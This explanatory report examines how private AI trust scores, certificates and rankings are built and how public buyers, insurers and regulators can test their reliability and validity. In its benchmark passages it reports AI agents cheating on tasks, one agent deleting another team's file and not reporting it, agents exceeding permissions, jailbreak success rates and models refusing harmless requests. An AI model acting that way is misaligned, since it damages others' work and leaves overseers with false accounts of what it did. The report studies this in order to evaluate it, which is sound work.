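# Private AI trust and awareness scores in procurement, insurance and regulation

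## What private AI scores are and who relies on them

Companies and nonprofits sell or publish scores, certificates and rankings as evidence of how trustworthy an AI system is. In August 2026, Carahsoft, a firm that resells technology to public bodies, announced that US government agencies could buy the vendor Tumeryk's "AI Trust Score" through existing purchasing contracts (Carahsoft, 2026). The announcement does not name any agency that had bought it.

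An official who buys a private AI score must decide what it justifies, such as choosing one chatbot over another or telling a legislator that the chatbot is safe. Insurers, standards bodies and lawmakers face the same decision with other private ratings, and the supply is growing. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which covers measuring and vouching for AI systems in general, and valued their output at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third parties made up a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap says the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, but the department wants the industry to grow, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

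### Trust scores, certificates and indices

A trust score is a number or grade that sums up several measured properties of an AI system, such as security, privacy and reliability. Tumeryk scores systems from 0 to 1,000, with higher numbers meaning more trust. A score indicates how far a system can be trusted, based mostly on tests of the system itself, and it applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. If the vendor replaces the underlying model a week later, the old score no longer describes the product in use. Tumeryk sells continuous monitoring, which helps only if the person relying on the score sees the updated number.

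Anyone who combines several properties into a single score also has to decide how to trade them off against each other, and the total doesn't show that decision. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, recent research shows that gains in privacy can reduce fairness and gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and no framework exists for settling such trade-offs.

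A certificate is a third party's statement that a system or an organisation meets a written set of requirements. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Freiberger and Buchmann, 2024) takes its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which describes certification as a "third party attestation". The result is normally a pass or a fail, based on an audit that may cover policies, contracts and records as well as test results. One example is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or searching a customer database. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the customer-service AI vendor Fin, the certificate lasts twelve months, provided that technical testing takes place at least every three months.

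Software can change the day after an audit, so a certificate may be out of date before it expires. The expiry date is a convention, though it makes a certificate look more durable than a score. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by a group of academics, auditors and technology firms, lists gradual change among the features of AI that are poorly suited to certification methods designed for static products.

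An index is a published ranking of several systems or companies on one scale. One example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In the July edition, the institute graded nine AI companies from C+ down to F, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. The institute publishes a new edition about every six months, and companies' positions can change considerably in that time. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

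The institute grades companies on their conduct, including how they treat whistleblowers and what they say about regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in use. The index therefore cannot help a buyer choose between two chatbots that run on the same company's model.

An awareness score is a number or grade said to show how conscious, self-aware or aware of its situation an AI system is. It may look exactly like a trust score or an index ranking, but awareness is much harder to define and measure, and a high score is no evidence that a system is secure or accurate.

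### The parties and the chain between them

Marlow Chat, a small fictional company, sells a chatbot that answers residents' questions about housing benefit. It rents the underlying language model from a large AI developer and adds its own instructions and documents. To win public contracts, Marlow pays one firm to test the chatbot and give it a trust score, and another to audit it and issue a certificate. The chatbot's trust score is 810 out of 1,000.

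Both firms are raters, private bodies that produce a score, certificate or index. Marlow is the rated party, the company whose system or practices they judge. A city council that reads the score and certificate before signing a contract is a relying party, and so is the insurer that considers them when it quotes Marlow a premium.

A fourth body may accredit the certifier. Accreditation is an outside body's finding that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's examples of accreditors are the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. In the full chain, the accreditor vouches for the certifier, the certifier vouches for Marlow, and the council acts on the result, quite possibly without reading the audit report or knowing the accreditor's name. Many private scoring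 tools have no accreditor. The institute argues in its report that firms in that position need to be open about their methods, since nobody else has checked them.

The council could also easily take Marlow's ratings for three opinions of the same thing, when each covers something different. The trust score rates the chatbot. The certificate may cover only how Marlow manages its AI work, and the Schwartz Reisman group says that people often mistake certificates of management systems for certificates of products. If the council then looks up the Future of Life Institute's index, it will find a grade for the developer that rents Marlow the model.

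Marlow pays both of its raters, an arrangement known as issuer-pays and long used in credit ratings. Freiberger and Buchmann cite a definition of third-party auditors that rules out any contractual relationship with the party they audit, so Marlow's paid certifier would not qualify. One organisation can also hold several roles. The company behind AIUC-1 says it certifies, audits and insures AI agents, in a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes computer-security standards.

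### Why buyers, insurers and officials want ratings

The council cannot examine the chatbot itself, because its purchasing officer has no access to the model and would not know what to look for. Marlow knows far more about the product's faults than the council does. Freiberger and Buchmann describe such systems as opaque and complex, and consider it impractical for users to verify that they are fair. They present certification as a way to narrow the gap in information. The British roadmap makes a similar case for third-party services to firms that lack the skills in house.

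Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, and that no standardised data exists for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time. This shortage is a good reason to want a rater. But a private rater faces the same shortage unless it runs its own tests, so there is also reason to ask where its evidence comes from.

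Relying parties also need to compare products. Five bidders may describe theirs using five different sets of ethical principles, and the Schwartz Reisman group cites a catalogue of more than 170 such sets. A common scale would let the council rank the bids, but only if every bidder has a rating from the same scheme. The group warns that without agreed objectives, purchasers will be unable to compare certificates.

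Purchasing officers also use scores to defend their decisions. They can more easily justify an award to a losing bidder or a public auditor with a number that somebody else produced. This motive deserves some suspicion, because an inaccurate score protects the officer nearly as well as an accurate one, at least until something goes wrong.

Labels have served buyers well in other fields. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, suggests that grades or certificates could help create a market for trustworthy AI. It cites ENERGY STAR, the voluntary label for efficient appliances, and LEED, a private nonprofit's certificate for green buildings. It also acknowledges that new certificates struggle to gain legitimacy and credibility. Appliances are an imperfect comparison because engineers agree on how to measure the electricity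 a refrigerator uses, but there is no agreed unit for trustworthiness.

### Four routes into official use

Purchasing is the most direct route. An agency can buy a scoring tool, such as the one Carahsoft offers, and run it on its own systems, or it can ask bidders to submit a rating. The Schwartz Reisman group urged government agencies to announce that they would favour certified AI systems, and thought that even informal notice a year or two ahead would get a market started. Several members of the group worked for firms that sell audits or verification, so they knew the subject but also had a commercial interest in that advice.

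A rating can affect whether a company gets insurance and at what price. The same report describes a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that covers certain kinds of AI underperformance and is supported by a separate validation service. It also describes a warranty from the start-up Armilla AI, which verifies a system and then guarantees measures such as its accuracy or fairness, with financial backing from reinsurers. In these arrangements, the party that relies on the test can lose money if the test is poor.

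A private rating can also gain standing, less visibly, when a recognised body adopts it or builds on it in a technical standard, which is a document of agreed practices that the body has approved. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began to let companies that hold AIUC-1 certificates display them in its STAR Registry, a public list of the security and privacy controls of cloud and AI providers. The certification firm BSI also offers the certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). SecurityBrief UK reports that Tumeryk's scanner is now an official assessment platform for RiskRubric, a framework for rating AI risk that is linked to the alliance. At IEEE, the engineers' association, a working group is drafting a method that would give an AI system seven scores, including accountability, transparency and privacy, as the foundation for a trust rating service. None of these organisations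 is a government, but a public buyer who asks for "a listing in a recognised registry" may end up relying on a private certificate that the tender never mentions.

The fourth route is legal reliance, in which a rule or contract gives a private rating official consequences. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five independent verification organizations. These are private bodies that the department approves to check AI models against standards for preventing harm. If a private party sues over injury or property damage, a developer whose model passed may use that as evidence, but only for the kind of harm the check covered. The developer may not use it against state enforcement. NTIA had raised the idea of stronger protection, a "safe harbor" that would shield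 certificate holders from some liability.

### Optional, expected and required ratings

How much a rating matters can depend on what happens to a company without one. While a rating is optional, Marlow may buy one for its brochure and the council may ignore it, so an inaccurate score misleads only those who choose to believe it.

A rating becomes expected when no rule demands it but going without one puts a company at a disadvantage. Outside audits of the largest AI developers reached roughly this stage in December 2026, when six companies that had joined an accord with the White House accepted an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) carries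 a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Customers and the administration can see if a company misses the deadline, though missing it breaks no law.

A rating becomes required once a tender, an insurance policy or a statute makes it a condition. Marlow can then no longer avoid a rater it thinks incompetent, and a mistaken score can shut a sound product out of the market or let a poor one in. Voluntary ratings do tend to become requirements. One group told NTIA that LEED, which began as a voluntary mark, had given lawmakers an objective standard they could use in building rules. If every insurer asks for the same certificate, Marlow needs it as much as if a law required it. Connecticut's pilot, by contrast, gives a rating legal effect but lets developers choose whether to take part.

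### Reliability and validity

AI researchers have borrowed terms from psychologists and education researchers, who have long had to judge tests of things they cannot see directly. One of these terms is reliability, the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If the rater gives Marlow's unchanged chatbot 810 on Monday and 690 on Thursday, the scores give the council no good reason to prefer Marlow to a rival with 780.

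Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Marlow's chatbot might earn its 810 largely by refusing rude requests. The score would then measure politeness under provocation and be a poor guide to whether residents get correct answers on housing benefit. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. Repeating the test would therefore not expose the fault. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

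Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later outcomes, such as incidents or insurance claims. An insurer could in principle use a score whose meaning is unclear, as long as vendors with high scores make fewer claims. Testing this requires recording the scores first and the claims afterwards, for enough vendors and over enough time to distinguish a pattern from chance.

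## Finding out how a trust score is calculated

To check whether Marlow's 810 is reliable or valid, the council first has to find out how the rater arrived at it. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but the choices the rater makes beforehand are harder to see and can determine which product scores highest.

### From test results to a grade

The rater first decides which properties count as trust. Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, an openly published method for rating models, agents and tools, factors in a model's downloads and its size in parameters. It also gives a model's record in head-to-head contests six times the weight of checks on real outputs. A purchasing officer who takes "trust" to mean security would probably not guess any of this from the name.

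The rater then chooses tests for each property. RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's rating system, tests reliability by repeating prompts and measuring how much the output varies, according to Sima's *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (2025). A chatbot that gives every resident the same out-of-date benefit rate would do well on such a test.

A person or a program must judge the answers. When a question has one right answer, software can compare the reply with it. Raters often have a second language model mark open-ended replies using written instructions, because reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow and expensive. The judging model makes mistakes. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of prompts, and the judging model misses a fifth of those answers and raises no false alarms, the rater records a rate of 8 per cent.

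The results come in different units, so the rater converts them to one scale, and the choice of method can change a ranking. In November 2026 the testing company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to make AI models break their rules. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the attackers succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the toughest model and 11.4 per cent against the weakest. A rater who subtracts each failure rate from 100 gets 99.7 and 88.6, about eleven points apart. A rater who sets the best model at 100 and the worst at 0 puts the same two models a hundred points apart, and this one test may then outweigh the others in the total.

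Collibra's *AI trust score*, a help page for its software, sets out a typical formula for combining factors into a total. Each factor gets a score from 0 to 100, and the total is the weighted average of these scores. Customers can change the weights, so two customers may see different totals for the same system. The total also updates when someone completes an assessment or links a related record, so it can change without anyone retesting the AI.

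Finally, the rater may convert the total into a grade. The security company Snyk (2026) divides its scale of 0 to 1,000 into four bands, with "medium" ending at 499 and "high" starting at 500. A one-point difference can therefore change a model's label, even though models 249 points apart can share the same one. Higher numbers on Snyk's scale mean more risk, so a score of 810 would be "critical" there but good on Tumeryk's scale.

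### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose the council is comparing two models and has their results on security, privacy and reliability, each out of 100.

| | Security | Privacy | Reliability | Total with weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 75 | 75.0 | 76.7 |

When security counts for half the score, model A's total is 0.50 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 70 = 77.5, which is 2.5 points ahead of model B. With equal weights and the same test results, model B leads by about 3.3 points. If privacy and reliability split the remaining weight equally, model A wins whenever security counts for more than about 43 per cent.

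Both sets of weights are defensible. A council whose chatbot handles residents' bank details might care most about privacy and prefer model B, while one whose chatbot only answers general questions might not. But a council has a problem if it adopts the rater's weights without knowing what they are, because the weights can decide whether a model passes. If the tender sets a pass mark of 75, model A passes when security counts for half the score and fails when all three properties count equally.

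### What four raters publish

Sima reported that, at launch, RiskRubric covered more than 40 models and tested each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial ones, which are written to provoke failures. RiskRubric is unusually open about its weights. The first version gave security 25 per cent of the total, reliability and privacy 20 each, transparency and safety 15 each, and reputation 5. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced a second version that drops reputation and adds "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its assigned limits. Security now counts for 20 per cent and each of the other five properties for 16.

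A change of method can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that scores 90 on reputation, 70 on every other original property and 40 on excessive agency would total 71.0 under the old weights and 65.2 under the new ones. The actual totals may differ somewhat, because Catteddu says the new version also adjusts scoring to the type of system.

Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), which anyone can download without an account, gives the conversion rules, including how RiskRubric combines the likelihood, impact and success rate of attacks and how it sets its thresholds. The raw evidence is less accessible. Sima promised detailed test logs "in the coming months" and said full test data would go to enterprise users. The age of a rating may also be unclear, because Sima wrote that the alliance refreshes its ratings monthly, whereas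 Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) describes daily scoring.

The second version also includes a confidence index, which depends on how many separate testing firms contributed to a score. The initial firms are Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. A high index means that several firms ran tests, which should expose mistakes made by any one of them. But the firms all follow the same methodology, so a fault in it could affect all their results.

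Much less is public about how Tumeryk calculates its AI Trust Score. OODA Loop's *New AI Security Tool Helps Organizations Set Trust Zones for Gen-AI Models* reports that the score draws on nine factors, including toxicity, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that the system reads. Intellyx's *Tumeryk*, an analyst's brief, describes the algorithm as proprietary. Buyers should expect to ask for the weights, without which nobody outside the company can work out how the nine results produced a score of 810.

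At the launch, Tumeryk (2025) called its metric "scientifically-based" and announced that DeepSeek R1, in a version packaged for NVIDIA's platform, was nearly twice as trustworthy as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison covered only one of the metric's nine factors, the disclosure of sensitive information, and Llama could have scored higher on the other eight.

Tumeryk now also has a beta version of its score for RiskRubric's second version. A buyer who sees an "AI Trust Score" in a bid therefore needs to ask which method produced it, because the Cloud Security Alliance's published weights don't show how Tumeryk's original formula works. *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Tumeryk's chief executive co-wrote the concept paper for the new version and helped develop its scoring, so one of the firms applying the method also helped write it.

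Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, builds its Model Trust Scores from other organisations' evaluations, adjusted for their relevance to the buyer's intended use. This is sensible because a test of programming skill should count for little when a council is choosing a model to explain housing benefit. Shattuck (2025), in *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case*, argues that some uses carry higher risks and need deeper evaluation. But relevance is a judgment and acts as another set of weights. Credo's scores also reflect the gaps in the public evidence, including the shortage of published responsible-AI results that Stanford HAI describes.

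The four dimensions Credo AI lists are capability, safety, speed and affordability. The last two matter to a buyer but have little to do with trust in the ordinary sense. Credo AI's *How to score, select, and scale third party AI for the enterprise* adds "overall fit" as a fifth. The company refers readers to a technical white paper for the method, and a buyer can look there for the list of evaluations and the rule for judging relevance.

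Gray Swan avoids most of these problems by giving no overall score on the front page of its tracker. It reports results from 17 benchmarks separately. These show, for example, that 1.4 per cent of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and that the model cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs on ordinary tasks. Readers who want a ranking have to choose the weights themselves. Gray Swan also publishes its methodology, an independence policy and a log of changes, and lets others reuse its chart data. It keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data.

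### What an average can hide

An agent can fail completely on one property and still get a high total. Under RiskRubric's new weights, an agent with perfect marks on five properties and zero for excessive agency would get 84 out of 100. Such an agent might explain the benefit rules flawlessly but close residents' claims without permission. A rater can guard against this by capping the total whenever any result falls below a minimum, and a buyer should ask whether the rater does this.

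Averages also hide failures within a single test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. A model could reach that figure by cheating occasionally in many scenarios, or by cheating every time in two of them and never in the rest. The second model would be much riskier for a buyer whose task resembles one of those two scenarios. The rate also doesn't measure how serious each incident was. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

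Some rates are per attempt, and attackers can try repeatedly. Gemini 4 Neon's rate on the chemical weapons test is 5.7 per cent per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried twenty times would have about a 69 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a defence can be weak even if the percentage on the report card is small.

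A property or use that nobody tested can drop out of the total. Suppose the rater never tests model A's privacy and divides by the remaining weights, as Collibra's formula does for any factor with a weight of zero. Model A's total rises from 77.5 to 83.3, because privacy was its worst result. Coverage also varies between models. Gray Swan's tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, so averaging each model's available results would compare them on different sets of tests. Even if the rater tests everything on its list, the list might omit something the council needs, such as handling questions from residents who write in Polish.

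The vendor may also have replaced the model since the test. Credo AI's *See Model Trust Scores for DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7, OpenAI o1* warns that new versions can have very different capability or safety scores. In Gray Swan's reports on two of Google's Gemini 4 models, dated six days apart in November 2026, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. If Marlow moved from one to the other to save money, the description "powered by Gemini 4" would still be accurate, but the old test result would no longer apply.

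### Scoring the model or the product

RiskRubric's first version rated only models. Catteddu acknowledges that this leaves unmeasured much of the "attack surface", the points where an attacker could get in. The second version also rates agents, which it tests on tasks from start to finish, and the servers that connect models to outside tools and data.

Marlow's additions to the rented model can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model alone. Marlow's filter makes it safer if it blocks a reply that the model would have given. But if Marlow links the chatbot to residents' case files, the chatbot could leak them, which the model alone could not do because it has never had access to them. And if Marlow's housing documents contain last year's benefit rates, the chatbot will give wrong answers however well the model scored.

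A model's score is useful for ruling out weak models early, and it costs the council little because one test serves every product built on that model. To choose between finished chatbots, the council needs tests of the chatbots themselves, with the instructions, documents and tools that residents will use, but with invented case files. These tests cost more, and Marlow has to repeat them when it changes the instructions, documents or tools. Intellyx says that Tumeryk scores both models and individual live prompts, so the council cannot tell from the vendor's name alone which kind of score a bidder is offering.

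### What to request, and how to read a refusal

Careful raters already keep or publish much of the information the council needs. Under the rules Catteddu sets out, firms testing for RiskRubric must keep their raw test material for audit, declare which version of the method they used, disclose when they are scoring their own or an affiliate's product, and get stable scores when they repeat a test. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks outside evaluators working inside the leading AI companies to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms.

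Raters can also disclose their sources of funding. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees. This example weakens any rater's claim that such disclosure is impossible.

| Request | What a refusal means for the council |
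|---|---|
| The date of the test and the version of the method | It cannot tell whether the score fits the current product, or compare it with an older score. |
| An exact description of the system tested: model version, instructions, documents, filters and tools | It should assume that the rater tested only the bare model. |
| The result for each property, and a list of anything left untested | It should assume that at least one result is poor or missing. |
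| The weights, conversion rules, grade boundaries and any caps | It cannot recompute the total, and should not use it to rank close bids. |
| Sample questions and answers, with the number of questions per property | It cannot tell whether the tests resemble its own use. |
| The marking instructions, and a comparison of the automated judge with human markers | An unknown part of the result may be marking error. |
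| Scores from repeated runs | A gap between two bidders may be chance. |
| The worst failures, with transcripts | It should run its own tests for severe failures before signing. |
| Who paid for the test, who owns the rater, and who helped to write the method | It should give the score no more weight than the bidder's own claims. |

A rater may have a good reason to withhold the full set of questions, as Gray Swan does, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. The council can instead ask for a few retired questions, or send an expert to read the current ones under a confidentiality agreement. If the rater refuses that too, the need to keep the questions out of training doesn't explain the refusal.

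The rater may also say that its contract with Marlow forbids disclosure. Marlow can usually waive such a term, so the council should make the same request to Marlow. If Marlow declines, the council knows that the bidder itself is withholding the evidence.

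## Testing whether a score measures what it claims

Suppose Marlow's rater answers all the council's questions. The council now knows how the rater arrived at 810, but it still doesn't know whether to believe the number. To help decide, the council can test whether a repeat gives the same score, whether different raters agree, whether the score tracks the property in its name, and whether it predicts incidents. The later tests take more data and time, and there is little point in starting them if the earlier ones go badly, because a score that changes at random can't predict anything.

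### Repeating the test

A repeat test needs several complete runs on an unchanged system. The rater should draw a fresh sample of questions for each run, since rerunning the same questions shows only how much the chatbot's answers vary. A rater can collect this data in days without outside help, so it has little excuse for lacking it.

Some variation between runs is unavoidable. Suppose a chatbot would give a harmful reply to 10 per cent of all the hostile prompts a rater might write. If the rater tries *n* of them, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / *n*), and about 95 per cent of runs will give a rate within two standard errors of the true one. With 200 prompts, roughly the number of adversarial prompts RiskRubric used at launch, that range is about 6 to 14 per cent. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 8 to 12 per cent. If a 1,000-point score consisted entirely of this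 failure rate, two runs of 200 prompts could easily differ by 30 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeat test of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

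In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers objected that the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They are right, and a buyer should apply the same reasoning to any two products 17 points apart on that scale.

Test makers often leave such margins out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a rater can't supply a margin, the council can't tell whether a bid scored higher on merit or by chance. If the rater can supply one, the council should treat bids within the margin as tied and decide between them on other grounds.

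### Comparing raters

Checking whether raters agree requires several raters' scores for the same versions of the same systems, from about the same date. Explaining any disagreement also requires each rater's results for each property.

Researchers have measured how closely raters agree on ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent raters' scores for the 924 companies that all six had rated, mostly using 2014 figures. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 would mean no relation. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

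The researchers then worked out what caused the disagreement and how much each cause contributed. They sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and estimated how each rater turned its category scores into a total.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
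| Scope | One rater counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Both count the same things, but one gives labour practices more weight | 6% |

The share for weights is small because the six ESG raters would still have disagreed widely if they had all used the same weights. A change of weights can still swap the positions of two closely matched AI models. For an AI score, the ESG finding suggests that publishing the weights is the easier part of disclosure, and that the council should spend more of its time on what the rater tested and how.

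Berg and colleagues also found that a company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with the same rater in the others. This pattern, which they call a rater effect, explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. If AI raters behave similarly, good scores from one rater in several categories are weaker evidence than they appear, because the rater's general opinion of the developer may have influenced all of them.

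Credit raters have an easier job because, as Berg and colleagues point out, creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability of default, and companies report their finances under mature standards. AI trustworthiness has neither advantage, so AI raters' scores will probably diverge as ESG ratings do. The comparison isn't exact, because AI raters can run live tests instead of relying on what companies report, which ought to reduce disagreement. Rating shopping can't explain the disagreement Berg and colleagues found, because investors pay for ESG ratings. But AI companies such as Marlow often pay their own raters, so rating shopping could add to disagreement among AI ratings.

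No comparable study of commercial AI raters seems to exist. The closest is a check reported in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared its own rankings of models with those from HELM, a large benchmark project at Stanford, on 14 benchmarks that both teams had run. On ten of these the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four the average was 0.25. Those four use software to look for an exact match in an answer the model writes freely, and the rankings probably differed because HELM first shows the model a few worked examples, which affects how it formats its answers. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but two competent teams did sometimes rank the same models differently on the same questions.

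Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence when they share a method, as RiskRubric's testing firms do. A council with two ratings of Marlow's chatbot can't calculate a useful correlation from them, but it can compare the results for each property and ask both raters to explain the largest difference.

### Checking the named property

To test construct validity, a rater first needs a written definition of the property being scored. It then needs the same systems' scores on other tests of that property and on tests of different properties, for many systems. The rater's ranking of the systems should be similar to the rankings from tests of the same property, but not to those from tests of different properties.

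Benchmarks often lack a settled definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended.

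As an example of poorly chosen questions, the review cites some benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's result doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. Marlow's rater could make the same mistake by testing the chatbot only on simple cases, such as a tenant with one job and no savings.

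Any rater could use the review's eight recommendations as a checklist: define the property, measure only that property, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, guard against models having already seen the questions, use statistics, study the errors and argue for the test's validity. The review covers only academic papers, so it leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

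Even a sensible test can become less informative once companies compete on it. Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that the site let providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best result raises the published score even when the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high by chance. If repeat scores for Marlow's chatbot have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will average about 31 points too high.

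The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent results: about 100 points for ten versions in one passage, and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades to nothing as new votes come in. It also says that every provider could test privately, and it promised to mark some scores "provisional" until enough fresh votes arrived. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the Arena and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in it. LMArena's point about fresh votes is good, but it doesn't apply to a rater who tests a chatbot once and issues a certificate. The council should ask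 Marlow how many versions it submitted and how many scores it received.

Companies can also train models for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes. Even if so, many commercial scores rely on that sort of test.

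*Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with measures of models' general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

Later evidence is more mixed. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently, especially tests of bias and of refusing harmful requests. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to each other, which fits the 2024 finding. But the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so safety scores do not always rise with capability.

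Desai and colleagues' most useful example for a buyer is BBQ, a common test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

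A safety score may also reward a model for refusing too much. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. If the council sees only the refusal result, it may choose the chatbot that refuses the most harmless requests from residents.

The way a rater marks answers also matters. In one analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests marked by a language model tended to rank models alike, whatever the tests were labelled as measuring. So when two such tests agree about Marlow's privacy, the agreement may come partly from how they were marked.

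Pasfield (2025) argues in *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* that a general score also becomes less useful the further a product's task is from the test questions. Pasfield, who works at the US Census Bureau, proposes certifying products for particular uses. Experts in the field would write questions and model answers, publish some as a guide and keep the rest hidden for the test. Marlow would have to pay housing-benefit advisers to write and maintain the questions, which is expensive but would test the product on the task the council is buying it for.

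A rater could object that trust is a broad idea whose parts need not go together. Desai and colleagues allow for this, citing the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate. The defence is reasonable, but a rater who uses it can't cite correlation between the parts as evidence that the score is valid. That makes it more important to show that the total predicts something.

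### Forecasting failures

Testing predictive validity takes the most data. After the scores are recorded, someone has to log serious failures for every system, including those with poor scores, over the same period and with the same definition of "serious". They also need to know how much people use each system, because a chatbot that holds a million conversations has more chances to fail than one that holds a thousand.

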